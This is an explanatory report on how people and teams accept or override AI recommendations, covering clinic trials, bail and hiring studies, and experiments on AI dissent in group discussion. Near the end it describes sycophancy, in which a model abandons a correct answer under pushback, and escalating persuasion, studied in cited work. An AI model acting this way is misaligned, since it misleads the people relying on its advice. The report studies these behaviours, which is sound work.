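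A team may accept a counterintuitive recommendation because several analyses seem to support it independently. Suppose one language model produces a market analysis, a financial forecast and a risk review, all of which support closing a profitable shop. If all three assume that the landlord will double the rent, they count as one piece of evidence, and the team should check that assumption against the lease.

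People also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). If the managers already wanted to close the shop, they might never ask why the AI recommended it, and so adopt its assumption about the rent without discussing it.

### Skills that fade with use

People can reject a wrong recommendation only if they can recognise the error, and long use of an AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without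 the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

That is a large drop for experienced doctors in a few months, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. Other changes between the periods, such as in the patients or the workload, could explain some of the difference. The doctors may also have kept their skill but changed a habit. Someone used to a highlighted box may search less actively when the AI is off, and might recover quickly once reminded. The study also covered only spotting growths on a screen, so it provides little evidence on whether people lose the ability to judge an AI's plan or diagnosis.

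The evidence is weaker for that kind of reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* says that viewpoint and survey papers warn of trainees accepting a model's answers too early. Trainees may be at greater risk than the colonoscopy doctors because they could fail to acquire a skill in the first place.

A doctor's loss of skill is hard to notice from the results of following an AI. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the doctor on 80%, with independent errors. By the earlier formula, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. If the doctor's accuracy falls to 60%, the AI is right in 86% of them, so she has more reason to defer to it than before. But she can now recognise only six in ten of the AI's errors, down from eight. If she defers more and therefore practises less, she may recognise even fewer.

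### Both errors in the same person

The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on recommendations. In the used-car experiment, the average participant rejected about three correct verdicts and followed two or three wrong ones over 16 cars, all within 17 minutes.

People can accept recommendations they should reject because they often decide whether to follow an AI based on factors that have little to do with whether it is right. They consider how sure they feel, whether they have just made a mistake, whether anything seems to support the recommendation, and how much work checking would take. These factors can change from day to day while the AI stays the same.

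Suppose a shop manager has had an excellent month. On Monday, the AI recommends halving her order of winter coats. She knows her customers and rejects the advice within seconds, but the AI has correctly predicted a warm winter. On Wednesday, she learns that her last order of sandals was far too large. On Thursday, the AI recommends ordering ten times as many umbrellas as usual, because someone accidentally added a zero to last year's sales. Less sure of her judgment, she spends an hour thinking of reasons why demand might rise, finds a good one and places the order. She relied on the AI too little on Monday and too much on Thursday, when a glance at last year's receipts would have shown her the error.

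Advising her to trust the AI more would have helped with the coats but would not have stopped the umbrella order. Mishra and colleagues found the same trade-off. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed it in 67.8% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 43.8% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who saw the partial verdicts with written explanations followed it in 77.4% of the cases where it was right but rejected it in only 35.4% of the cases where it was wrong.

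## What happens to outcomes when people can follow or override the AI

People reject some sound recommendations and accept some bad ones, and both kinds of error add to the number of wrong decisions. Two teams can therefore follow an AI equally often but differ in how many good decisions they make. Suppose each team disagrees with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 60 of those cases and the team in the other 40. Both teams follow the AI 60 times. The first follows it in 45 of the cases where it is right and 15 of the cases where it is wrong, and so makes 70 good decisions, 45 by following the AI and 25 by overriding it. The second follows it in 35 and 25, and makes only 50.

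Outcomes depend on which recommendations people override. Laboratory experiments can measure this effect directly, but it is harder to measure in hiring, courts and clinics, because nobody sees what would have happened if the person had decided differently.

### What laboratory experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

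On average, people working with an AI did clearly better than people working alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored about 2.3 points lower. Compared with people alone, the combination had an average *g* of +0.64. Its difference from the better of the person or the AI depended heavily on the task and on which of them was stronger.

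| Experiments | *g* of the combination against the better of human or AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People chose among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the last two rows. Both used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at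 deciding when to trust their own answer. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Comparing the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, as with the optimizer's curse. The effect should be small where one side was clearly stronger. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Suppose an AI alone makes five errors in 100 cases, one of them fatal, and a doctor with the AI makes six, none of them fatal. The hospital should prefer the doctor with the AI. The meta-analysis also did not separate surprising recommendations from routine ones, so it can't show whether people do better or worse than usual when the AI contradicts them.

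Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in their first analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

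AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check, and the paper is a preprint. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies both found that people usually do better with an AI than without one, but usually worse than the AI would do alone.

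### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Unlike laboratory researchers, who know the right answer to every question, an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the results and could overrule them, for example by hiring an applicant with a poor score over one with a good score.

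The firms introduced the test at different times in their 131 locations, which made it possible to compare hiring with and without it. According to an early summary of *Discretion in Hiring*, workers stayed about 15% longer when the firms used the test.

To judge the exceptions, the researchers compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If they had overruled the test because they knew something useful about an applicant, they should have ended up with better workers than other managers did. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more. The researchers also examined hourly output at some of the firms and thought it unlikely that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

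This method doesn't require any information about the people the firms turned away. But it compares managers' overall results, so it can't identify which individual exceptions were good. A manager who made twenty exceptions, five of them excellent, would look much like one who made twenty poor ones that did slightly less damage.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) came closer to separating good overrides from bad ones in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it. The decisions were made between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

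A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 75% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 75% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done. The researchers estimated it from the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose three judges see similar groups of low-scoring defendants:

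1. The strictest releases 70% of them, and 10% of those released commit misconduct.
2. The next releases 80%, and the figure is 11%.
3. The most lenient releases 90%, and the figure is 12%.

Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives about 13%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. The actual calculation is more elaborate, but it depends on the same extension beyond the observed data. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line in several other ways.

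On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The number of overrides barely predicted a judge's success, whereas in the hiring study frequent exceptions went with worse results. The one clear difference in background was that the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

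The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The researchers consider this part of their evidence only suggestive.

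Judges could also have goals that the study did not measure. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the comparison is fairer than it would be for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

Both studies, like the one at Tapestry, found that overrides made outcomes worse on average. But an employer or court that banned overrides for that reason would also lose the good ones.

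### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treat a wide range of illnesses. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one means there is advice the clinician may want to read. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still ignore the advice. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies below.

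Red alerts contradict something the clinician has just done, but not all of them are counterintuitive. For example, Penda set the tool to give a red alert when vital signs were missing, and a clinician who forgot to take a temperature is unlikely to be surprised by one. An alert that her diagnosis is wrong is much harder to accept.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians read the notes and looked for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

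In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. Together with the percentages, this implies that physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half of them.

Patients reported less of a difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Several of the study's authors worked at Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

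Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by something such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided what counted as a failure.

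| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the care itself looked better when experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of being rated appropriate were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But several specific measures showed no improvement, including whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics and whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

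The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000.

Those totals limit how many overrides could have been sound. Even if every clinician who followed the advice fully was right to do so, at least 89 of the 805 who followed it partly or not at all had good reason, and at least 521 did not. Under-reliance was therefore the more common error in the experts' judgment. But they judged from records, and a clinician may have known something about the patient that she didn't write down.

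### How care can improve when patients do no better

The clinics' two results, better care and about the same number of treatment failures, can both be true for several reasons.

Many treatment errors make no difference to how a patient feels two weeks later. A red alert may stop a clinician from prescribing an antibiotic for a cold, for example, but the cold will be gone by then either way. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, while only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The two studies counted different things in different visits, but most errors evidently did not lead to a failure that anyone could detect within 14 days. Avoiding unnecessary antibiotics also has benefits, such as less drug resistance, that come later and partly to other people.

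The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented 16% of failures, matching the earlier fall in diagnostic errors, the group with the tool would have had about 15 fewer failures than the group without it. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 13 in either direction, so a trial of this size would usually miss the effect. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

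The raw percentages are also misleading. They slightly favour working without the tool, but after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with it, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

An uneven spread of patients could produce such a reversal. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. In a hypothetical example, treatment without the tool fails for 1% of patients at clinic A and 3% at clinic B, and the tool lowers both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 2.4%. If three-quarters of the patients without the tool go to clinic A and three-quarters of those with it go to clinic B, the overall failure rate is 1.5% without the tool and 2.0% with it, so the tool looks harmful overall even though it helps at both clinics.

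Some of the improvement may have been only in the notes. Physicians in both studies judged care largely from what clinicians wrote, and a tool that prompts clinicians for missing details will produce fuller notes. A clinician who examined two patients equally well might get a better rating for the one whose examination she recorded. The saving on antibiotics is some evidence that treatment changed as well, but it was small and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

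The trial makes a large benefit within two weeks unlikely. Its estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a small benefit is still quite possible. The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but a trial this size could easily miss rare cases.

### When people and an AI can beat either alone

People who can override an AI will do better than both the AI and themselves only if they are good enough at settling disagreements. Let *d* be the share of cases in which exactly one side is right, and *r* the share of those in which it is the AI. Let *q* be the share of them in which the team ends up with the right answer. If the team is right whenever both sides are right and wrong whenever both are wrong, then

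gain over the better side = *d* × (*q* − the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*).

This formula applies to the bird and hotel experiments if the people's errors were independent of the AI's. Real errors usually overlap, so the last three rows are approximate.

| | Hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases in which only one side was right (*d*) | 48% | 36% |
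| Share of these the team had to settle correctly to match the better side | 69% | 61% |
| Share it did settle correctly (*q*) | 60% | 86% |

The hotel reviews offered more to gain because people and the AI disagreed more often. People failed because they could not tell which of them was right.

By the same formula, a doctor and an AI can correct each other only if they make different errors. If each is right 80% of the time and they always make the same mistakes, *d* is zero and neither can correct the other. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right in 32% of cases. A team that chose the right answer in 70% of those cases would be right about 86% of the time overall.

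As an AI improves, people have to become more selective about overriding it. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, again with independent errors. When only one of them is right, it is the AI in 89% of cases. People who choose correctly in 80% of these cases will therefore get worse results than if they had always followed the AI.

Private information can get them over that bar by helping them identify which cases to override. In this example, the people are right and the AI is wrong in 3.5% of all cases. If all of those cases involve a fact that the AI lacks, such as the festival next door to the umbrella shop, and they override the AI only in those cases, the team is right 98.5% of the time. The stronger bail judges may have been doing something like this. The weaker ones also had information that the algorithm lacked, but could not tell which of it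 mattered.

People can learn when to follow the AI and when to override it if they find out promptly who was right, but most of the laboratory experiments gave them no chance to learn this. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

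The combinations slightly outperformed the better of human or AI alone when participants received this feedback (*g* = +0.12) and slightly underperformed it when they did not (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help people only once they have seen which kinds accompany wrong answers. But the +0.30 figure is uncertain and comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence as tentative.

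Feedback at work is often one-sided. A judge may hear about it if a defendant she released commits a crime, but she never finds out if someone she detained would have caused no trouble. Similarly, a manager sees how the people he hired turn out, but not how the people he rejected would have done. Ten years of this kind of experience can make someone more confident without making them better at choosing when to override the AI.

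In the 2025 study at Penda, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of their visits that triggered one fell from 45% to 35%. This is good news if the alerts were mostly sound, as the experts in the later trial thought. But an alert shows only that the AI disagrees with the clinician, not which of them is right, so clinicians who learn to avoid alerts would also learn to repeat the AI's mistakes.

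When people can't tell which answers to trust, they can instead divide the work in advance, so that the AI does the parts it is better at and people do the rest. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried a fixed division like this, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The 2026 update compared teams with the better of human or AI alone, and found better results in experiments where the two divided the work in some way. Those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether the division itself was responsible.

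## How group discussion handles an AI's dissent

In most of the experiments so far, people considered the AI's advice on their own. In a company or a hospital, people often discuss a surprising recommendation in a meeting, where they respond to one another as well as to the AI. Groups tend to repeat what everyone already knows, settle early on the option most members favour, and defer to senior people, so they may not tell good advice from bad any better than an individual would, even though a group knows more than any of its members. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which groups relied on an AI's decisions even more than individuals did.

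### Facts that only one person knows

Imagine three managers choosing between two sites for a new shop. They know seven facts between them, all favourable and all equally important.

| Site | Advantages all three know | Advantages only one manager knows |
|---|---|---|
| Station Road | Low rent, large windows, free parking | None |
| Market Square | Longer opening hours | Ann: a rival shop is closing. Ben: a bus stop is coming. Carla: the landlord will pay for the refit. |

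Suppose three managers are choosing between two sites. Each knows the same three advantages of Station Road and two advantages of Market Square, so all three arrive at the meeting preferring Station Road. Together they know four advantages of Market Square, which makes it the better site. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts they hold separately. Stasser and Titus introduced the task in 1985, and researchers have since used it widely to study why groups make poor decisions. Discussions tend to reinforce what members have in common, as *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) notes, and the facts that only some members know go unshared.

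This happens partly because a shared fact has more people who might mention it. If each manager has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A fact that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time, and all three private facts come up in only about 6% of meetings. Social habits make this worse. When Ann says that a rival is closing, nobody else can confirm it, so it carries less weight than the low rent, which everyone already knows about. And if the managers start by asking who prefers which site, they find that they agree and may never discuss the facts.

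If an AI teammate has read all three managers' files, it will recommend Market Square, which all three find counterintuitive. Each manager also sees two colleagues who think the AI is wrong. Their agreement is weak evidence because all three opinions rest mainly on the same three facts about Station Road, but it feels strong to the managers. If the AI has read only the managers' shared briefing, it will recommend Station Road and make them more confident in the worse site.

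### An informed AI and a partly informed one

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations with 215 German-speaking students in 81 teams. Each team had up to 30 minutes to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Every member received the same 16 of the 40 facts, and these favoured the wrong candidates. Each of the other 24 went to only one member.

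Of the 25 teams without an AI, 7 chose Gamma, barely more than would be expected from guessing among four candidates. In 23 of the 25, at least one member had preferred the team's choice before the discussion. Only one team chose Gamma when none of its members had favoured Gamma at the start. Teams mostly chose among opinions their members already held and rarely formed a new one through discussion.

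Another 28 teams of three could consult "Alex", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. These teams chose correctly more often than the teams without an AI. They mentioned 79% of the facts that only one person held, and a member's earlier preference for Gamma no longer predicted the team's success. In 10 of the 28 teams, the final choice matched the members' earlier preferences as little as possible. The University of Mannheim's summary of the study, *AI as a Team Member* (2026), says that the AI kept recommending the option people most rejected, which led them to consider facts they had overlooked.

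In the remaining 28 teams, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the third person's facts. It recommended one of the wrong candidates, and 8 of these teams chose Gamma, about the same share as without an AI. All 8 already had a member who preferred Gamma. Yet the 28 teams discussed more information than any others, and their members questioned the AI's answers more than twice as often per person as those in teams with the informed version.

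They were right to doubt the recommendation, which was worthless. But this version of Alex also held eight accurate facts that neither person knew, and the team needed them to see why Gamma was best. By the university's account, teams often discussed the AI's contributions and then rejected them because no member could check them against their own knowledge. The informed version had an easier task, since at least one team member could confirm each fact it gave. A group can avoid losing useful facts by judging them separately from the AI's recommendation.

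The informed AI's success is hard to interpret because its recommendation was always right, so a team that copied it without any discussion would have scored perfectly. The wider discussion suggests that teams did more than copy, but the experiment did not test how they would handle an equally well-informed AI that drew the wrong conclusion.

### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

Long before AI, organisations worried about groups agreeing too quickly appointed a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option whatever they privately think. Lee and colleagues' summary of decades of research reports that this encourages discussion and makes groups less likely to put agreement ahead of a good decision. It also reports that the objections lack authenticity and that the person who raises them can lose the group's acceptance.

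In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated other people's thinking more than devil's advocates did. One likely reason is that listeners can dismiss an assigned objection as part of the role. A sincere dissenter also risks her standing by saying something unpopular, which suggests that she has a reason for it.

An AI's objection is also stronger evidence against a plan when the AI has analysed the plan for itself than when it has been told to oppose whatever the group favours. Suppose a group is 80% sure that its plan is good, and an AI that does its own analysis objects to 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Under the earlier method of multiplying odds, its objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 3.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 47%. An AI told to oppose the group objects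 to every plan, so its objection leaves the probability at 20%.

The second AI can still be useful, but only when it raises a specific objection that the group can check. For example, if it points out that the lease forbids selling food, someone can read the lease. The group learns nothing from being told only that it may be overlooking risks, because the AI would have said that about any plan.

An AI's objection therefore resembles sincere dissent when the system would have reached the same conclusion without anyone asking it to disagree, and it resembles a devil's advocate when disagreement is its assignment. The two can produce identical text. A group that doesn't know which it has can describe the opposite plan in a separate conversation and see whether the AI objects to that too. Even an AI of the first kind differs from a sincere human dissenter, because it has no standing to lose.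 That makes it a convenient devil's advocate, since no employee has to play the unpopular role, but its persistence says little about how good its reasons are. (A sycophantic AI has the opposite fault and drops a sound objection as soon as people push back.)

### Experiments with an AI devil's advocate

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang, Ming Yin and colleagues built a devil's advocate from a language model for groups that already had an AI's recommendation. They reported that when the devil's advocate argued against that recommendation, it could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. Unlike in the other uses, the objections here protect the group from the AI instead of from its own consensus.

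Lee and colleagues studied whether an AI's objections could help a junior person who disagrees with senior colleagues. They recruited 48 people in Korea and split them into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each senior expected 20,000 won, while the junior expected 15,000 plus up to 5,000 more if the seniors approved of the junior's contribution, so disagreeing with them could cost the junior money. Everyone received 20,000 in the end. The groups discussed whom to promote and which business partner to choose. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer stability and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious option.

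Each group completed one task in an ordinary online chat and another in a chat where OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with both the discussion and the decision when the AI took part, and juniors gained the most. Participants also reported slightly more effort with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. An AI that argues against the majority may make disagreement feel more normal, so that the junior no longer has to start it. But these results are participants' own ratings, so they cannot show that the groups chose better options or that juniors changed any decision.

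A contrarian AI can also make people less willing to speak. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into three-person groups for ten-minute online discussions. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents with ordinary human names, and participants were not told. The agents were either supportive or contrarian. Contrarian agents lowered both psychological safety (people's sense that they can speak up without being punished for it) and the quality of the discussion as judged by outside raters. Supportive agents improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged.

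Differences between the two experiments may explain their conflicting results. Lee and colleagues' AI intervened at intervals, in groups where one person already had reason to disagree but feared the consequences of saying so. In the other study, the AI agents took part continuously and most participants could not tell they were machines, so a contrarian agent probably came across as a difficult colleague. An AI's dissent is therefore likely to help most when someone in the group privately shares it.

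The best evidence on decisions comes from a hidden-profile task with a known answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. Each person knew four public and two private facts about each candidate, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. An AI followed the discussion in two-thirds of the groups, but it was not given the facts about the candidates or the correct answer.

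Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how much each of three interventions would help:

1. A summary of the discussion, for when people were losing track of the facts.
2. A nudge to someone who had said little.
3. A devil's advocate message presenting another candidate, for when the group was agreeing quickly without exploring alternatives.

If the highest rating was above 70, the model wrote that message. In some groups it wrote to each member privately, and in others it wrote to the whole group.

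| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that all voted for the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts mentioned about that candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with either kind of AI, which is a large improvement, but the sample leaves its size uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.3). In the second row, only the difference between 1.7 and 2.3 was statistically significant. Even the groups that shared the most left out more than half of the private facts about the best candidate.

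A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for someone. Some of the gain may have come from helping members agree, so the gain could be smaller in an organisation that decides by majority. Córdova and colleagues did not test the three interventions separately, so nobody knows how much the devil's advocate contributed. It is meant to slow agreement, so the summaries may account for much of the gain.

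*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, also had a language model guide groups through a hidden-profile task, but its results were less encouraging. According to Córdova and colleagues, that kind of help led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. Even after someone mentions a fact, the group must give it enough weight to change its mind.

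### How an AI member changes the talk between people

An AI that joins a discussion also takes up time and attention, even when it isn't objecting. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, compared 37 student teams of three people with 37 teams of two people and a GPT-4 teammate. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon or in the snow.

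The AI wrote about as many messages as a person did, but its messages were several times as long, despite instructions to keep them short. It used more leadership and planning language than its human teammates and often drove the group's decisions. It also repeated itself and added less new information than people did. The people in these teams used more social language than those in all-human teams, as if they had left the planning to the AI and focused on keeping the conversation friendly.

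In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, published a smaller randomised one, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. It compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes. Graffius (2026) describes the results in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The AI, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, talked the most and contributed the least new information. The students who worked with it responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the team. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the less valued they felt.

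Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, accepts these findings for the conditions tested but thinks the title claims too much. The researchers used one talkative AI persona and never varied how much it talked, so its dominance may not be what made students feel less valued. The teams with an AI also had one fewer person. A student in such a team has only one other human to respond to, which could change the conversation even if the AI were silent. Choi and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. The 2026 study also had no strong measure of decision quality, so it shows that students felt less valued but not that they made worse decisions.

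Still, this repetition can hinder dissent. In the shop example, the meeting succeeds only if Ann, Ben and Carla each say something that nobody else knows. They have less chance to do so if the AI fills the chat by repeating at length that the rent is low and the parking is free. People can also easily miss a warning from such an AI, because they have learned that it mostly repeats known points.

An AI can also shape a discussion through its vocabulary. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) compared objects an AI had given a name, such as "gems", with objects it had not, and found that people adopted the AI's words when talking to each other. If an AI calls one site "the safe option" and people pick up the phrase, that wording may affect their choice even after they have rejected the AI's recommendation.

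### Professional boundaries at Procter & Gamble

Laboratory studies of group discussion usually give strangers invented facts to discuss. In a company, what people know depends largely on their profession, and an AI may change what each profession contributes. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day developing product ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

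Researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones when working without AI, but both groups produced proposals that balanced the two when they used it. Individuals with AI also matched the quality of pairs without it. The gain came mainly from better initial ideas, and people's judgment remained valuable for choosing among them. Córdova and colleagues add that pairs with AI did not perform significantly better than pairs without it.

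The experiment mainly measured the quality of the proposals, their balance between technical and commercial ideas, and how participants felt. It did not test what a pair does when the AI rejects a plan they both like. It does suggest that an AI can raise another department's likely objections before anyone from that department joins the discussion. A chemist might learn from the AI that shoppers dislike refill packs, and change her proposal. But she would still have to ask a colleague in sales for private information, such as whether the company's largest customer has just agreed to stock refill packs.

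## How an AI teammate should put forward an unwelcome proposal

Whether an AI's objection helps a group depends partly on how the AI raises it and how it responds to disagreement. The AI can fail in two opposite ways: sycophancy, where it withholds a correct objection or drops it when people push back, and escalating persuasion, where it answers a challenge with more rhetoric instead of more evidence.

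### Dropping a correct answer

An AI is sometimes right to change its answer under pushback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model moves from a correct answer to an incorrect one, from progressive sycophancy, in which it moves from an incorrect answer to a correct one. A team wants the AI to change its answer only if it has found an error in it.

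*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 short conversations. Each contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. The study also ran every conversation without the pushback, to subtract the answer changes that would have happened anyway.

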